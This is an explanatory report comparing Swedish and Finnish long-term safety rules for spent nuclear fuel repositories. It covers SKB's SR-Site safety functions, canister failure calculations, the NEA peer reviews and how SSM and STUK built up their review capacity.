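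When the doses are certain, Finland is slightly stricter than Sweden for both small and large groups. The Finnish limit of 100 microsieverts applies to a village with a well, which is closer to Sweden's small group, for which SSM accepts about 140 microsieverts. For large groups, STUK accepts 1 to 10 microsieverts, compared with 14 in Sweden. The Finnish limit looks about seven times weaker only if its 100 microsieverts for a village is compared with Sweden's 14 for large groups.

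For the period after the first several thousand years, STUK regulates the release itself, with a yearly limit for each nuclide, meaning each radioactive form of an element. The limits are in gigabecquerels, and one gigabecquerel is a billion radioactive decays per second.

| Nuclides | Limit (gigabecquerels a year) |
|---|---|
| Long-lived, alpha-emitting radium, thorium, protactinium, plutonium, americium and curium | 0.03 |
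| Selenium-79, niobium-94, iodine-129, neptunium-237 | 0.1 |
| Carbon-14, chlorine-36, caesium-135, long-lived uranium | 0.3 |
| Tin-126 | 1 |
| Technetium-99 | 3 |
| Zirconium-93 | 10 |
| Nickel-59 | 30 |
| Palladium-107 | 100 |

Posiva has to divide each release by its limit, and the results must add up to less than one, so the releases cannot all reach their limits at once. For example, 0.04 gigabecquerels of iodine-129 is 40 per cent of its limit and 0.15 gigabecquerels of carbon-14 is 50 per cent, which gives an acceptable total of 0.9. Adding 0.3 gigabecquerels of technetium-99, which is 10 per cent of its limit, would break the rule by bringing the total to 1.0.

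The regulated quantity changes from dose to release because calculating a dose requires Posiva to assume where people will live, where their water will come from and what they will grow. A release depends mainly on the fuel, the canister, the clay and the rock, which change more slowly and predictably than life at the surface. For very distant times, the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Considering Timescales in the Post-closure Safety of Geological Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (2009) recommends supplementing doses and risks with other kinds of argument.

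Under the Finnish decree, the effects of a repository may at most equal those of natural radioactive materials in the earth's crust, and they must be insignificant on a large scale. To turn that principle into a limit for each nuclide, STUK must still have made assumptions about how each one reaches and harms people. The advantage is that STUK made them in advance, so Posiva cannot adjust them to improve its result.

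STUK also expects the engineered barriers to effectively limit releases into the rock for at least about 10,000 years. This covers the period when the fuel is most dangerous, and the expectation does not depend on how people live.

### What each country can overlook

The Swedish method is good at including unlikely events. SKB has to add up the contributions from different scenarios, so it can give a large earthquake a low probability but cannot leave it out of the total. The drawback is that the total does not show what produced it. A favourable probability, a large lake and a strong canister can each lower it by the same amount. SSM therefore requires SKB to show how much each scenario contributes and how credible its assumptions are, and reviewers have to check these details.

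In Finland it is easier to show that a slow leak is acceptable, because Posiva can compare the release with a fixed list of limits and does not have to justify assumptions about who drinks the water. However, Posiva may average releases over 100 years at most, so it could not spread a 1,000-year leak over 100,000 years as in the example above.

The dose and release limits may not apply to the earthquake itself, because they cover only the "expected evolution" of the repository, and STUK classes rock movements that threaten canisters as rare events. Posiva has to assess the probability of these events and, where possible, the resulting doses or releases. The probability of significant exposure must be "very low", but STUK does not say how low. A developer would therefore have a reason to classify a scenario as rare if it might not meet the limits, and the regulator has to decide whether that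 classification is justified.

A release limit is also the same wherever the material ends up, though the same amount of iodine-129 would matter much more in a village's small lake than in the Baltic. STUK partly addresses this by requiring dose calculations for the later period too, using simplified models of the surface and the same kind of village. The 2018 guide sets no dose limit for these calculations.

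Neither country's main calculation includes people who accidentally drill into the repository. In Sweden, SSM wants a separate estimate of how drilling would affect others, but SKB need not calculate the dose to the drillers. In Finland, STUK treats drilling as another rare event, and Posiva may assume it will not happen for the first 200 years.

Sweden's approach seems better for sudden, unlikely events, and Finland's for slow leaks in the distant future. Neither is clearly safer overall, because the result depends heavily on how closely the regulator examines the assumptions.

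### Changes since 2020

Sweden has kept its criteria. SSM still lists the 2009 regulations on its website, and the consolidated Swedish text, *Strålsäkerhetsmyndighetens föreskrifter och allmänna råd om skydd av människors hälsa och miljön*, still defines harm by the 1990 recommendations. Regelrådet (2025), a Swedish body that reviews proposed regulations, examined rule changes in September 2025, but these were for new types of reactor. SSM expects to write new regulations if Sweden adopts the system for radioactive waste proposed by a government inquiry, according to *Ny kärnkraft i Sverige* (2025), its response to that inquiry.

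Finland is changing much more. The Finnish Parliament (Riksdagen, 2026) has adopted a new Nuclear Energy Act, and the government's bill, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle ydinenergialaiksi ja siihen liittyviksi laeiksi*, gives 1 January 2027 as the starting date. STUK is rewriting its own rules to match, and planned to finish them by the end of 2026 without changing the required level of safety. The Estonian climate ministry circulated this plan with *Soome tuumaenergia seaduse alusel antud määruste piiriülene keskkonnamõju strateegiline hindamine* (Kliimaministeerium, 2025).

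According to STUK's *SMB-bedömningsbeskrivning*, an environmental report on the draft rules, dose limits will replace the nuclide limits. The safety case, now a separate set of documents, will also become part of the facility's general safety analysis. STUK considers this closer to international practice.

STUK's draft, *Strålsäkerhetscentralens föreskrift om långtidssäkerheten vid slutförvaring av kärnavfall*, refers to the dose limits in the new Act and gives no figures of its own. An applicant would calculate doses to a self-sufficient household for each evolution that the design has to withstand, using models that deliberately overstate releases and exposure. Calculations based on probability would only supplement these. The draft drops the fixed minimum period of several millennia, and the applicant would instead choose the period to analyse and justify that choice.

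This makes the Finnish rules simpler, but the estimated dose 200,000 years from now will again depend on an imagined household and its well, a problem the nuclide limits avoided. Overstating the dose guards against false reassurance, provided the applicant and STUK agree on what counts as an overstatement.

Posiva received its operating licence while the old Act was still in force, but it will presumably have to write its next justification of long-term safety under the new rules.

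## How do safety functions turn a million-year claim into things that can be checked?

Nobody can measure the risk from a repository in the year 500,000. SKB therefore lists what each part of the repository has to keep doing, such as holding back water or staying below a certain temperature. It calls these tasks safety functions and sets a numerical limit for each where it can. Engineers can check the limits one at a time, partly by measuring the repository as they build it and partly by calculating how it will change.

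SKB published an early version of the method in its *Interim main report of the safety assessment SR-Can* (2004) so that reviewers could criticise it before SKB relied on it in a licence application. SR-Site, the 2011 assessment of Forsmark, uses a revised version.

### The eleven steps

SKB divides SR-Site into eleven steps:

1. List the features, events and processes that could affect safety, using earlier assessments and international databases.
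2. Describe the canisters, clay and tunnels as they will be at the start, and the rock as it is before anyone digs.
3. Describe outside influences, mainly future climate and human activity.
4. Describe each process inside the repository, such as corrosion, and decide whether to model it or leave it out.
5. Define the safety functions.
6. Choose the input data.
7. Work out a reference evolution, which is one reasonable account of the next million years.
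8. Select further scenarios.
9. Analyse each scenario, first for whether the canisters stay intact and then for what would escape if they did not.
10. Add supporting analyses, for example of human intrusion, and recheck the processes left out earlier.
11. Draw conclusions about compliance, and about what to change in the design and the research programme.

The reference evolution assumes that the last glacial cycle, which took about 120,000 years, repeats eight times. A variant adds global warming. SKB does not expect the climate to follow this pattern, but uses it as a baseline for examining how conditions could turn out worse.

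### Functions, indicators and criteria

SR-Site has 14 safety functions for containment: three for the canister, six for the buffer, one for the tunnel backfill and four for the rock. Each has at least one safety function indicator, a property that someone can measure or calculate. Where possible, SKB also sets a criterion, the value that marks the safe side. Posiva's equivalents in Finland are called performance targets. Six of SKB's functions give an idea of the range:

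| Safety function | Indicator | Safe side |
|---|---|---|
| Canister keeps out corrosion | Thickness of copper remaining | Above zero |
| Buffer stops water flowing past the canister | Hydraulic conductivity; swelling pressure | Below 10⁻¹² metres per second; above 1 megapascal |
| Buffer suppresses microbes | Density | "High" |
| Buffer clay keeps its properties | Temperature | Below 100°C |
| Rock supplies water that does not erode the clay | Dissolved positive ions, counted by charge | Above 4 millimoles per litre |
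| Rock does not shear the canister | Slip along a fracture at the deposition hole | Less than 5 centimetres |

The criteria are estimates of where trouble might begin, and they change as knowledge improves. For microbes, SKB required a buffer density above 1,800 kilograms per cubic metre in 2004, but by 2011 it asked only for a high density, with no number. It also cut the acceptable slip from 10 centimetres to 5, and lowered the temperature at which it expected the buffer to freeze from 0°C to −4°C.

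A criterion is also different from a design requirement. The copper shell must be five centimetres thick when the canister goes into the ground, but the criterion for the following million years is only that some copper remains. SKB derived close to 30 design requirements from SR-Can and some later analyses. An inspector can check these directly by measuring the copper, weighing the clay or looking at the rock. Whether the criteria will be met after that can be checked only by reviewing the calculations.

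SKB treats a missed criterion as a reason for caution and further analysis, which may show that the repository still meets the risk limit. Satisfying every criterion does not by itself guarantee that the repository meets the limit. One early warning came in 2004, when SKB found that a backfill of clay and crushed rock would probably not swell with enough pressure. The reference design in SR-Site uses bentonite clay instead.

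### What could defeat each function?

SKB finds most of its scenarios by asking how each safety function could be lost. A canister can fail in three ways, by corroding through, collapsing under pressure, or breaking when the rock shifts. The buffer can also fail in three ways, by letting water flow through it, freezing, or turning into a material with worse properties. SKB combines the canister failures with the buffer failures and looks for any way they could happen.

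SKB also searches beyond the reference evolution. To assess whether the canister could collapse under pressure, it considers badly made iron inserts, clay that swells harder than planned, and ice sheets thicker than those of the last glacial cycle. It concludes that the canister would withstand the load even under the most severe ice conditions that SKB considers plausible from the past two million years. It also rules out freezing and harmful changes to the clay.

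That leaves two ways a canister could fail: corrosion after the buffer has eroded, or an earthquake that makes a fracture slip across a deposition hole. When SKB cannot rule out a scenario, it normally assumes the scenario will happen and assigns probabilities only to particular events within it, such as a large earthquake.

Choosing scenarios by asking how each safety function could fail is better than imagining possible futures, because a reviewer who doubts the result can pick a function and propose another way it could fail.

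### From meltwater to a dose at the surface

The corrosion route begins with fresh water diluting the salty groundwater at repository depth in Forsmark. The groundwater is salty partly because a sea covered the site until about 5,000 years ago, and its dissolved ions help hold the wet clay together. The fresh water could be meltwater from an ice sheet or rain seeping down over thousands of years. If the ion concentration falls below the criterion, clay that has swollen into a fracture can break up into fine particles and drift away with the water.

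Most canisters are not exposed to this. In SKB's model of the rock, almost 5,000 of the 6,000 canister positions do not meet a water-bearing fracture. A few per cent of positions might meet water dilute enough to erode the clay. In about 1 per cent, or some 60 positions, erosion could remove enough clay within a million years for water to flow past the canister.

SKB (2011) estimates that inflowing water could wash about 100 kilograms of clay out of a hole early on without impairing the buffer. Larger losses matter because they let flowing water carry sulphide to the copper much faster than it can diffuse through intact clay. Diffusion alone would let sulphide remove at most a few millimetres of the five-centimetre shell in a million years. SKB found that sulphide is the only substance in the groundwater that could corrode through a canister, and only where the clay has gone.

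SKB assumes that the corrosion attacks a band 35 centimetres high, reaching halfway round the canister. It does not count the time the iron insert would last after the copper had corroded through. Water then fills the canister, and radioactive material leaves the fuel in three ways. A small part dissolves almost at once and escapes as a pulse. Another part comes out over hundreds to thousands of years, as the metal in the fuel assemblies corrodes. The rest comes out as the fuel itself dissolves, about one ten-millionth of it each year.

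The rock does little to reduce the dose once a canister has failed. In SR-Site's central calculation, about two litres of water flow each day through the hole where the first failure occurs, and that water takes only about six years to reach the surface. On average, the rock reduces the dose in this calculation by a factor of about three.

A single fracture brings in the dilute water that erodes the clay, then the sulphide that corrodes the copper, and finally carries the released material away. Clay, copper and rock therefore perform worst in the same few deposition holes, where the slow dissolving of the fuel provides much of the remaining protection.

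At the surface, SKB assumes that people live at the most contaminated spot at the worst time, eat only food grown there, and take half their drinking water from a contaminated well. It ignores the long periods when ice or sea would cover Forsmark and nobody could live there.

SKB also uses the same chain to decide what the builders should avoid. SKB will reject a canister position if a fracture crossing the position also cuts right round the tunnel or crosses four or more neighbouring positions. A geologist in the tunnel can check for these fractures but not for the erosion that the rules are meant to prevent. SKB acknowledges that its results are sensitive to assumptions about how common such fractures are and how well the rejection rules work.

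### The numbers

In SR-Site's central case, corrosion breaks an average of 0.12 canisters in a million years, or roughly one canister for every eight repositories. The first failure comes after 114,485 years. The average dose peaks at 0.18 microsieverts a year, just over 1 per cent of the 14 microsieverts that correspond to the Swedish risk limit.

The average is low partly because a failure is unlikely. If SKB assumes that the first canister failure is certain, it calculates a peak of 3.2 microsieverts a year from the slow release. The initial pulse, lasting some decades, would add a short peak of almost 4 microsieverts from iodine-129 alone. Both peaks are below 14 microsieverts, and for anyone worried about risk dilution, this comparison is more useful than one based on the average.

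SKB also ran cases in which water flows past the canisters from the beginning, as if the clay had never worked as a barrier. That raised the central peak only from 0.18 to 0.27 microsieverts. In 2008 SKI had asked SKB to show that it understood how flowing water might erode the clay, and this calculation limits how much erosion could raise the dose. Changing the assumed relation between a fracture's size and how easily water flows through it raised the peak more, to as much as 0.63, and both changes together raised it to 0.96. The model of the rock therefore seems to be a bigger source of uncertainty than the model of erosion.

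Earthquakes add a similar amount. SKB estimates the probability that an earthquake breaks a canister at 0.08 over a million years and about 1 in 40,000 over the first 1,000 years. The worst corrosion case and the worst earthquake case together total roughly a tenth of the limit. By the Finnish measure, releases in the central corrosion case are about a thousandth of STUK's nuclide limits.

SKB corrected parts of SR-Site after publishing it. In October 2011, it changed the predicted number of canister failures in one passage from between zero and two to an average of less than one.

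The updated assessment produced similar results. The update's figures below come from its December 2022 radionuclide report. SKB revised the main report three years later.

| | SR-Site | Update |
|---|---|---|
| First corrosion failure, central case | 114,485 years | 93,141 years |
| Corrosion failures across ten simulated fracture networks | 56 | 45 |
| Peak average dose from corrosion, central case (microsieverts a year) | 0.18 | About 0.2 |
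| Peak average dose from earthquakes | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Peak average dose if the buffer has also gone after an earthquake | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Dose corresponding to the risk limit | 14 | 14 |

The 56 and 45 failures include several entries for the same hole with different failure times, presumably because SKB tried different sulphide levels. Each entry also has only a small probability, so the totals are not forecasts of how many canisters will break.

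The first failure moved forward by more than 20,000 years because SKB changed its erosion and corrosion model and corrected an error in it. The calculation is therefore far less precise than the six digits in 114,485 imply. The doses barely changed, which is reassuring, but SKB reused its models of how radioactive material travels and recalculated only some of the corrosion cases.

Some results were much worse. If people abandoned the repository without filling and sealing all of it, canisters near the open tunnels could corrode through before the end of a glacial period some 66,000 years from now, and the dose would exceed the limit. If a drilling crew brought up pieces of fuel and someone later farmed the contaminated soil, the dose could be very high. Neither case counts towards the total risk. SKB takes the first as a reason to seal the repository properly and points out that the second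 uses several pessimistic simplifications.

### Failures that the criteria can miss

An indicator covers only a failure that someone has thought of. SKB's starting list draws on decades of work in several countries, so an obvious omission is unlikely, but people still suggest new ways to fail. One suggestion was that copper corrodes in oxygen-free water, which SKI had asked SKB to study in 2008. SKB thought the evidence weak but sensibly calculated the effect as if the mechanism were real, and found it negligible.

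On/off criteria have a different problem. A buffer that barely meets its criterion counts as working, even if it has already lost a lot of clay, while one that is slightly worse counts as failed. In 2004 SKB accepted that a simple comparison with a criterion could not capture several aspects of how the repository will change. It partly makes up for this by also calculating gradual changes, such as the loss of copper.

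Two failures may also have worse consequences together than either would alone. After analysing the scenarios one by one, SKB looked for combinations and found only one that needed a new calculation, in which an earthquake breaks a canister and the clay around it then erodes. The peak dose was more than twice that of the earthquake alone, but still about one-fortieth of the limit. SKB dismissed some other combinations with what it describes as relatively simple arguments. That may be justified, but a reviewer has to examine each argument because there is no calculation to check.

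The best protection against an overlooked failure is to calculate the consequences of failure without specifying a cause. SKB assumed, for example, that all 6,000 canisters have a large hole from the first day. The resulting dose falls below typical Swedish background radiation after about 10,000 years, but after a million years it is still about three times the risk limit. If the clay is also missing and the rock retains no radionuclides, the dose stays above background for much longer and falls to about that level after a million years.

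These results are useful because they put a rough upper limit on the harm from broken canisters, whatever broke them. However, every case assumes that the tunnel backfill works and that the rock has the low groundwater flow and favourable water chemistry SKB expects at Forsmark. The results would be of little use if SKB were seriously wrong about the rock.

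## What did the NEA's international review teams examine and conclude?

The Nuclear Energy Agency sent teams of foreign experts to review two of SKB's safety assessments, SR 97 in 2000 and SR-Site in 2012. Both teams concluded that SKB's work was good enough for the next step and recommended many improvements. Neither team judged whether the repository would meet Swedish safety rules, which was the regulators' job.

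### How a review works

The Nuclear Energy Agency (2011) had organised more than 15 reviews of safety cases for deep repositories by the time SR-Site was ready. Its *International Peer Reviews for Radioactive Waste Management* (2005) describes the review procedure.

A country sends the NEA a letter requesting a review and pays the full cost. The two then negotiate terms of reference, which set the questions and list the documents for the review. The NEA picks the experts, but the country can discuss the mix of skills, nationalities and employers it wants. The NEA also checks with the country for conflicts of interest before finalising the team.

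The team meets the developer at an orientation seminar and then sends it 150 to 450 written questions. The developer usually has three or four weeks to answer each batch. The team takes up any remaining doubts at a one-week workshop, where the experts question the developer's staff and work out a common view in private. At the end of the week, the chair presents the team's first impressions at an open meeting. The country can point out factual errors in the draft report, but the chair and the NEA secretariat decide what to do about them. Each expert contributes four to six weeks of work and speaks as an individual, not for an employer.

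The NEA calls its review process non-adversarial and does not intend it to approve or reject a programme. It believes a country gains more from going through the review than from the final report. A developer that expects advice has less reason to hide weak points, but the review team cannot make anyone follow its advice.

| | SR 97 | SR-Site |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | SKI, with SSI's agreement | Swedish government |
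| Duration | December 1999 to May 2000 | May 2011 to June 2012 |
| Team | 8 members | 10 members and an observer |
| Chair | Margaret Federline, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Michael Sailer, Öko-Institut, Germany |
| Main question | Can SKB's method produce a credible safety case? | Is the safety case sufficient and credible for the licensing decision? |
| SKB's next step | Investigate sites with deep boreholes | Obtain a government licence |

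### SR 97: ready to look for a site

SR 97 described three hypothetical repositories, using data from three real places in Sweden. The government had asked SKB to show, before drilling in at least two municipalities, that KBS-3 had good prospects of meeting the new safety rules. The municipalities also wanted the authorities to endorse KBS-3 again.

SKI drafted the terms of reference and agreed on them with the NEA. The team sent SKB more than 200 questions in January 2000 and three more sets in February. At least two team members examined each major part of the assessment.

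The Nuclear Energy Agency's *An International Peer Review of Safety Report 97* (2000) concludes that KBS-3 rested on well-established science and appeared possible to build. The review team found nothing that SKB had to resolve before it started looking for a site. The team supported starting the search, partly because SKB could not improve the assessment much further without data from a real site.

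The team was less satisfied with the assessment itself. SKB had not formally justified its choice of scenarios or properly documented its computer models, and readers could not always tell why it had labelled one value "realistic" and another "pessimistic". The team also wanted SKB to consider more fully whether meltwater from an ice sheet could carry oxygen down to the copper. SKB had good arguments against this possibility, but had given them in discussion and not fully in the report.

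The team's more basic complaint was that it could not see how SR 97 would help SKB set criteria for choosing a site, which SKB had given as a purpose of the assessment. Pessimistic assumptions and simplified rock data had hidden some of the differences between the three sites. Such an assessment can show that all three are safe without helping much to choose between them.

The team also noted that SR 97 was SKB's first full assessment of KBS-3 since the original one in 1983. It recommended more frequent assessments, partly so that staff would keep their skills. SKB published the next two after gaps of seven and five years. It also began to derive its scenarios from safety functions.

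It is hard to know how much of this improvement came from the NEA team, because SKB's work was also reviewed by others. SKI commissioned its own consultants, whose comments appeared in *Opinions on SKB's Safety Assessments SR 97 and SFL 3-5* (2000), and SKI and SSI (2001) published a joint review a year after the NEA's. SKI took the NEA review seriously enough to have it translated, as *Internationell fristående expertgranskning av Säkerhetsrapport 97* (2000).

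### SR-Site: sufficient for a licence decision

The second review took place while SSM was examining SKB's licence application. Dverstorp (2011) set out the review's questions on behalf of SSM in *Terms of Reference for an International Peer Review of SKB's Post-Closure Safety*. Dverstorp, who had co-edited the regulators' review of SR-Can, also passed the team's questions on to SKB.

The rules on impartiality barred anyone who had helped SKB or Posiva develop the disposal method or the safety case. In practice, the tests were whether an expert had worked for either company in the past two years or had contributed significantly to a safety case in the past four. An expert whose employer had recently worked for either company had to show that they were independent of that work.

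The team's ten members came from seven countries. They included a copper corrosion specialist from Germany's materials research institute, professors from Zurich and Tokyo, and staff of the French and Spanish waste organisations. The team sent SKB three rounds of questions and held hearings in Stockholm in December 2011.

The Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Post-closure Radiological Safety Case for a Spent Fuel Repository in Sweden* (2012) calls SR-Site "sufficient and credible for the licensing decision at hand". The review team found no major omissions. It thought SKB was among the world leaders in studying how spent fuel dissolves and how microbes might affect a repository, and it praised the way SKB involved local communities. It also approved of the scenario method, which had been a weak point in SR 97.

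Many of the recommendations concerned the move from research to construction. For example, SKB said at the hearings that it expected no corrosion failures in its reference evolution if it could reject every deposition hole where more than about one litre of water a year would flow through each square metre of rock. But builders often inject grout into fractures to keep tunnels dry, which can make a wet position look dry. The team therefore backed SKB's plan to test each position with a narrow pilot hole first and to reject any hole crossed by a grouted fracture. It also wanted SKB to settle its rejection rules before it started digging.

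The team also asked for more full-scale tests of installing the clay and the canister, especially in wet conditions. SKB's design left a one-centimetre gap between them. If the clay blocks absorbed moisture from the tunnel air and swelled, the canister might no longer fit.

The team also found SKB's control of its own data weak. Nobody independent checked that the modellers had used the final data and copied them correctly, which the team considered below the norm in some other countries. The team asked for more research on past earthquakes around Forsmark, because SKB's estimate of canister failures relied on records covering about 1,000 years or less.

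### What the team left to others

The experts relied on their own knowledge and on what they considered good international practice, and did not examine SKB's calculations and individual input values in detail. The whole team spent about one person-year on the review, or roughly a working month for each member, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's slides for the public meetings in June 2012, *The Post-Closure Radiological Safety Case for a Spent Fuel Repository in Sweden* (2012). The supporting documents alone came to 64 reports.

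That is enough time to judge whether SKB used sensible methods and whether it overlooked anything important, but not enough to rebuild its models. A review of this kind would probably not catch an error like the one SKB later corrected in its model of erosion and corrosion.

Under the terms of reference, SSM was responsible for assessing compliance with Swedish regulations, and the international review was not a formal part of licensing. SSM had to carry out its own review, which it expected to take at least two years, and the government had to make the decision.

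SKB blurred this distinction when it welcomed the result. SKB's *International review*, a news item from the day of publication, reported that the team had found that the method met all the specified requirements and was sufficiently safe. The team had called the programme "capable in principle" of fulfilling the requirements of the next licensing steps. SKB's claim had some basis, because the team had also called KBS-3 well suited to meeting all safety requirements, but the team never tested the repository against those requirements.

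The NEA does not intend its reviews to approve a programme, but the Swedish government partly invited that reading by asking whether the safety case was sufficient for a licensing decision. Most readers would take a yes as approval.

### How much is the verdict worth?

A foreign team can compare SKB with other programmes, which a Swedish regulator may find harder to do. The criticism of SKB's data control, for example, depends on knowing what is normal elsewhere. A team of ten specialists can also cover fields from rock mechanics to public consultation, although many topics probably depended on one or two people.

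The second review was unusually open. Pescatore (2014), in *The International Peer Review under Aegis of the OECD/NEA*, notes that SSM posted videos of the question sessions with SKB on its website. Only the team's internal papers stayed private. Outsiders could therefore see the experts' questions and SKB's answers as well as the final verdict.

The reviews are weaker on independence, because few people know this subject well and many of them know one another. Claudio Pescatore of the NEA ran the secretariat for both reviews and had organised four in Sweden by 2012. Federline sat on the bureau of the NEA committee that oversees the reviews. Another member of the SR 97 team was a main author of a Japanese assessment that the NEA had recently reviewed. In 2012, the French member was preparing his own organisation's licence application for a repository. Reviewers and developers can expect to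 swap roles, which encourages them to share knowledge but may also discourage harsh verdicts.

Appointing Sailer as chair offset this to some extent, because his institute, the Öko-Institut, is an independent institute for applied ecology that also advises non-governmental organisations. Still, most of the team worked in nuclear waste management and presumably accepted deep disposal in principle, so the panel was unlikely to question the whole approach.

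The standard the review team applied was not entirely independent of SKB either. The team found SR-Site consistent with NEA guidance and credited SKB's long participation in international working groups. Those groups help define good practice, so a developer that takes part in them is likely to do well in a review based on that practice.

Some advice also had little effect. In 2000, the first team asked SKB for more realistic descriptions of the repository alongside its pessimistic ones. In 2012, the second team was still asking for "best estimates". For each radioactive substance, SKB had chosen the future landscape that gave the highest dose. It had then added these doses together, even though the different landscapes could not exist in the same place at once. The team suggested using the single landscape with the highest combined dose, which would still be cautious.

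SKB had good reason to prefer pessimistic figures, which are easier to defend to a regulator. But such figures make it hard to see which parts of the repository matter most, and the 2012 team suspected SKB might have overdesigned it. Both teams also had trouble seeing how SKB used its safety results in practical decisions.

The most serious limitation is that it is unsettled whether the copper canister corrodes in oxygen-free water. The 2012 team accepted SKB's reassuring calculation only on the assumption that two copper atoms corrode for every hydrogen molecule produced. The calculation would not apply to a different reaction, and the team wrote that the question "must be resolved".

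The team considered the safety case sufficient, even with this question about its main barrier still open, because SKB had identified the problem, had started new experiments and would need further permits before it could build or operate anything. A stepwise process should work this way, provided that a later step can still stop the project. However, Dverstorp's terms of reference describe the government's licence as the last step with broad public involvement, and the one that would settle both the method and the site. An answer that arrived after the licence would therefore come too late for the municipalities to use their veto. The government did not decide until 2022, which allowed ten more years of debate about copper.

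Pescatore suggests that many of the 2012 review's conclusions may also apply in Finland, because Posiva uses the same design in similar geology. Posiva submitted its construction licence application later that year. The suggestion seems reasonable for the fuel, the clay and the copper, including the open question about corrosion. The team's conclusions about fractures and groundwater at Forsmark are much less useful for Olkiluoto, where Posiva needed evidence from its own rock.

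## How did STUK and SSM become able to judge the safety cases?

Both regulators started reviewing the companies' work many years before either company applied for a licence. They also hired outside experts and had some of the most important calculations repeated independently. This took far more work than an international peer review. The NEA's team spent about one person-year on SR-Site. Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) reports that STUK and its experts have spent more than 250 person-years supervising and assessing the Finnish repository since 2000. That is about ten people working full time throughout.

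### What the developer knows and the reviewer does not

SKB had worked on KBS-3 for almost 30 years when it applied for a licence in 2011. SSM asked a British consultant to read the main report of SR-Site and say what needed closer review. In *Initial Review of SR-Site Main Report*, Bennet (2012) approved of SKB's method but could not trace, from that report alone, one of its most important results, the estimate of how many deposition holes might lose their clay and how many canisters might then fail.

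The explanation was in other reports, which often cited others in turn. It was also unclear where the safety assessment ended. For example, SKB's main report on copper corrosion cited a 1986 paper on how dissolved substances move, although SKB had tested when that paper's method was valid in a much newer report. Bennet could not tell whether SKB still relied on the older analysis.

A patient reviewer can follow such a trail to the end, but will find it much harder to learn what the developer tried and dropped, or which assumptions its own staff doubt. A regulator that first sees the design in a licence application has little chance of learning this in time.

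### STUK rehearses the review

After Parliament ratified the decision-in-principle in 2001, Posiva could start building Onkalo, an underground research facility at the Olkiluoto site. STUK oversaw the excavation. It also reviewed Posiva's research plans every three years, examined parts of the safety case as Posiva wrote them, and regularly visited the laboratories and factories where Posiva was testing its technology.

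In 2006 STUK assessed the gaps in its staff's knowledge. It decided to keep the key expertise in-house and buy in the rest, and it trained its own reactor specialists to review Posiva's above-ground plant and operational safety. It later contracted the Finnish research centre VTT and several foreign experts to support the review and build independent models.

The economy ministry required Posiva to submit a draft of its construction licence application by the end of 2009. STUK used this draft to practise reviewing, as three of its staff explain in *Regulatory Review and Assessment of the 2012 Construction License Application* (Heinonen, Paltemaa and Hämäläinen, 2014). Until then, STUK had kept a list of safety concerns and discussed them with Posiva one by one. STUK found that settling one concern often did little to help it understand the whole, and that the connection with safety was not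 always clear. It therefore wrote a review plan that started from the safety requirements and set out what it expected the application to show for each one.

STUK also updated its guides before the application arrived, but Heinonen said in *How to ensure regulator readiness for license application review?*, a presentation to senior regulators, that the most difficult part was deciding how much evidence was enough for a construction licence. Nobody had licensed such a facility before, and STUK tried several kinds of issue lists and traffic-light ratings to work out what Posiva needed to have ready.

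When the application came at the end of 2012, STUK first checked whether it was complete enough to review. It sent back some documents, most importantly those that classified the plant's systems by their significance for safety. The full review involved about 70 experts and took about 20 of the 250 person-years. Most of the 250 went into the preparation and into supervising Posiva since then.

STUK has had a core group of outside geoscientists since the decision-in-principle. They visited Onkalo with STUK's inspectors and questioned Posiva's staff at workshops. *The disposal site and underground construction* (Chapman, Bath and colleagues, 2015), their review of the application, found nothing that should stop STUK from giving a positive appraisal, but listed work that Posiva should finish before excavating disposal tunnels. Some of Posiva's requirements for the rock used words such as "low"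 and "limited", which the group called "not acceptable for regulatory purposes" because nobody could check them.

The group also doubted one of Posiva's instruments, a probe that measures how much water flows into a borehole. Few organisations other than Posiva and SKB had used it, and Chapman and colleagues suspected it might count some inflows twice. Posiva had used the probe's readings to calibrate the model of water-bearing fractures, so an error could have spread to many results. A reviewer who had read only the safety case would probably not have thought to question the probe.

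### SSM hires almost half of its reviewers

SSM and its predecessors prepared in much the same way. They reviewed SKB's research programmes, ran their own research and set up groups of outside experts to follow the site investigations. Their 2008 review of SR-Can served as practice for reviewing the licence application.

SSM reviewed SR-Site in phases. In the first, from March 2011 to the end of 2012, it looked for gaps and assessed whether the application was good enough for a full review. In the second, SSM gave its outside experts narrower assignments on the issues that might decide the outcome. About 30 experts or organisations took part and provided almost half of SSM's total review capacity, according to Strömberg and Dverstorp.

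SSM had published 94 of the experts' reports and sent SKB 70 requests for more information by September 2017, when Sonnerfelt and Bratt presented the review to the environmental court (*Strålsäkerhetsmyndighetens resultat*, 2017). Some requests needed only a short clarification, but a few led to new research. For example, SSM sent 17 questions about the mechanical strength of the canister in September 2012, and SKB answered the last two in March 2014 (SKB, *Svar till SSM på begäran om komplettering rörande kapselns mekaniska integritet*, 2014).

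SSM first tracked issues in a large database, which proved too elaborate to use. It then switched to marking each issue with one of three colours. A red issue could decide the outcome alone, a yellow one could do so together with others, and a green one was not critical. A reviewer who wanted to mark an issue red had to persuade colleagues and then discuss it with SSM's management. SSM did not publish the colours, because it expected them to change. Outsiders could therefore read each expert's criticism, but they could not see how seriously SSM was taking it until the final review report, which has about 700 pages on long-term safety.

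SSM also had to decide how much evidence was enough. For the first licence, it asked only whether SKB had the prospects of meeting the requirements. Before construction, it would expect a description of the intended design, and before trial operation, a description of the facility as built. SSM accepted an open question if it was unlikely to have much effect on the harm the repository might cause. Where necessary, it considered whether SKB could analyse the uncertainty better or reduce it by improving the design.

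This last test is partly a judgement about the company. SSM could make it with some confidence because it had watched SKB respond to criticism for decades. The drawback is that a capable developer can get its first licence with quite a lot of work unfinished.

### Repeating SKB's calculations

SSM's rules require it to base its judgement on a close review of the applicant's documents, its own analyses where needed, and the comments it receives from others (SSM, 2018). SSM did its own calculations to verify a selection of SKB's results and to see what happened under different assumptions.

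*Further Reproduction of SKB's Calculation Cases and Independent Calculations* (Penfold, 2014) rebuilt five cases in which SKB had assumed that the canister, the clay or both were damaged or missing from the start. Penfold used different software. Working from SKB's documents also tested whether they were complete. The reproduction took considerable trial and error, but the results usually agreed with SKB's to within a factor of two to five. *Reproduction of SKB's Canister Failure Calculations* (Mohanty and Pensado, 2014), by an American team, used a simplified model and came within a factor of five of SKB's results. The team also calculated two cases that SKB had not considered, and neither was significantly worse than SKB's own.

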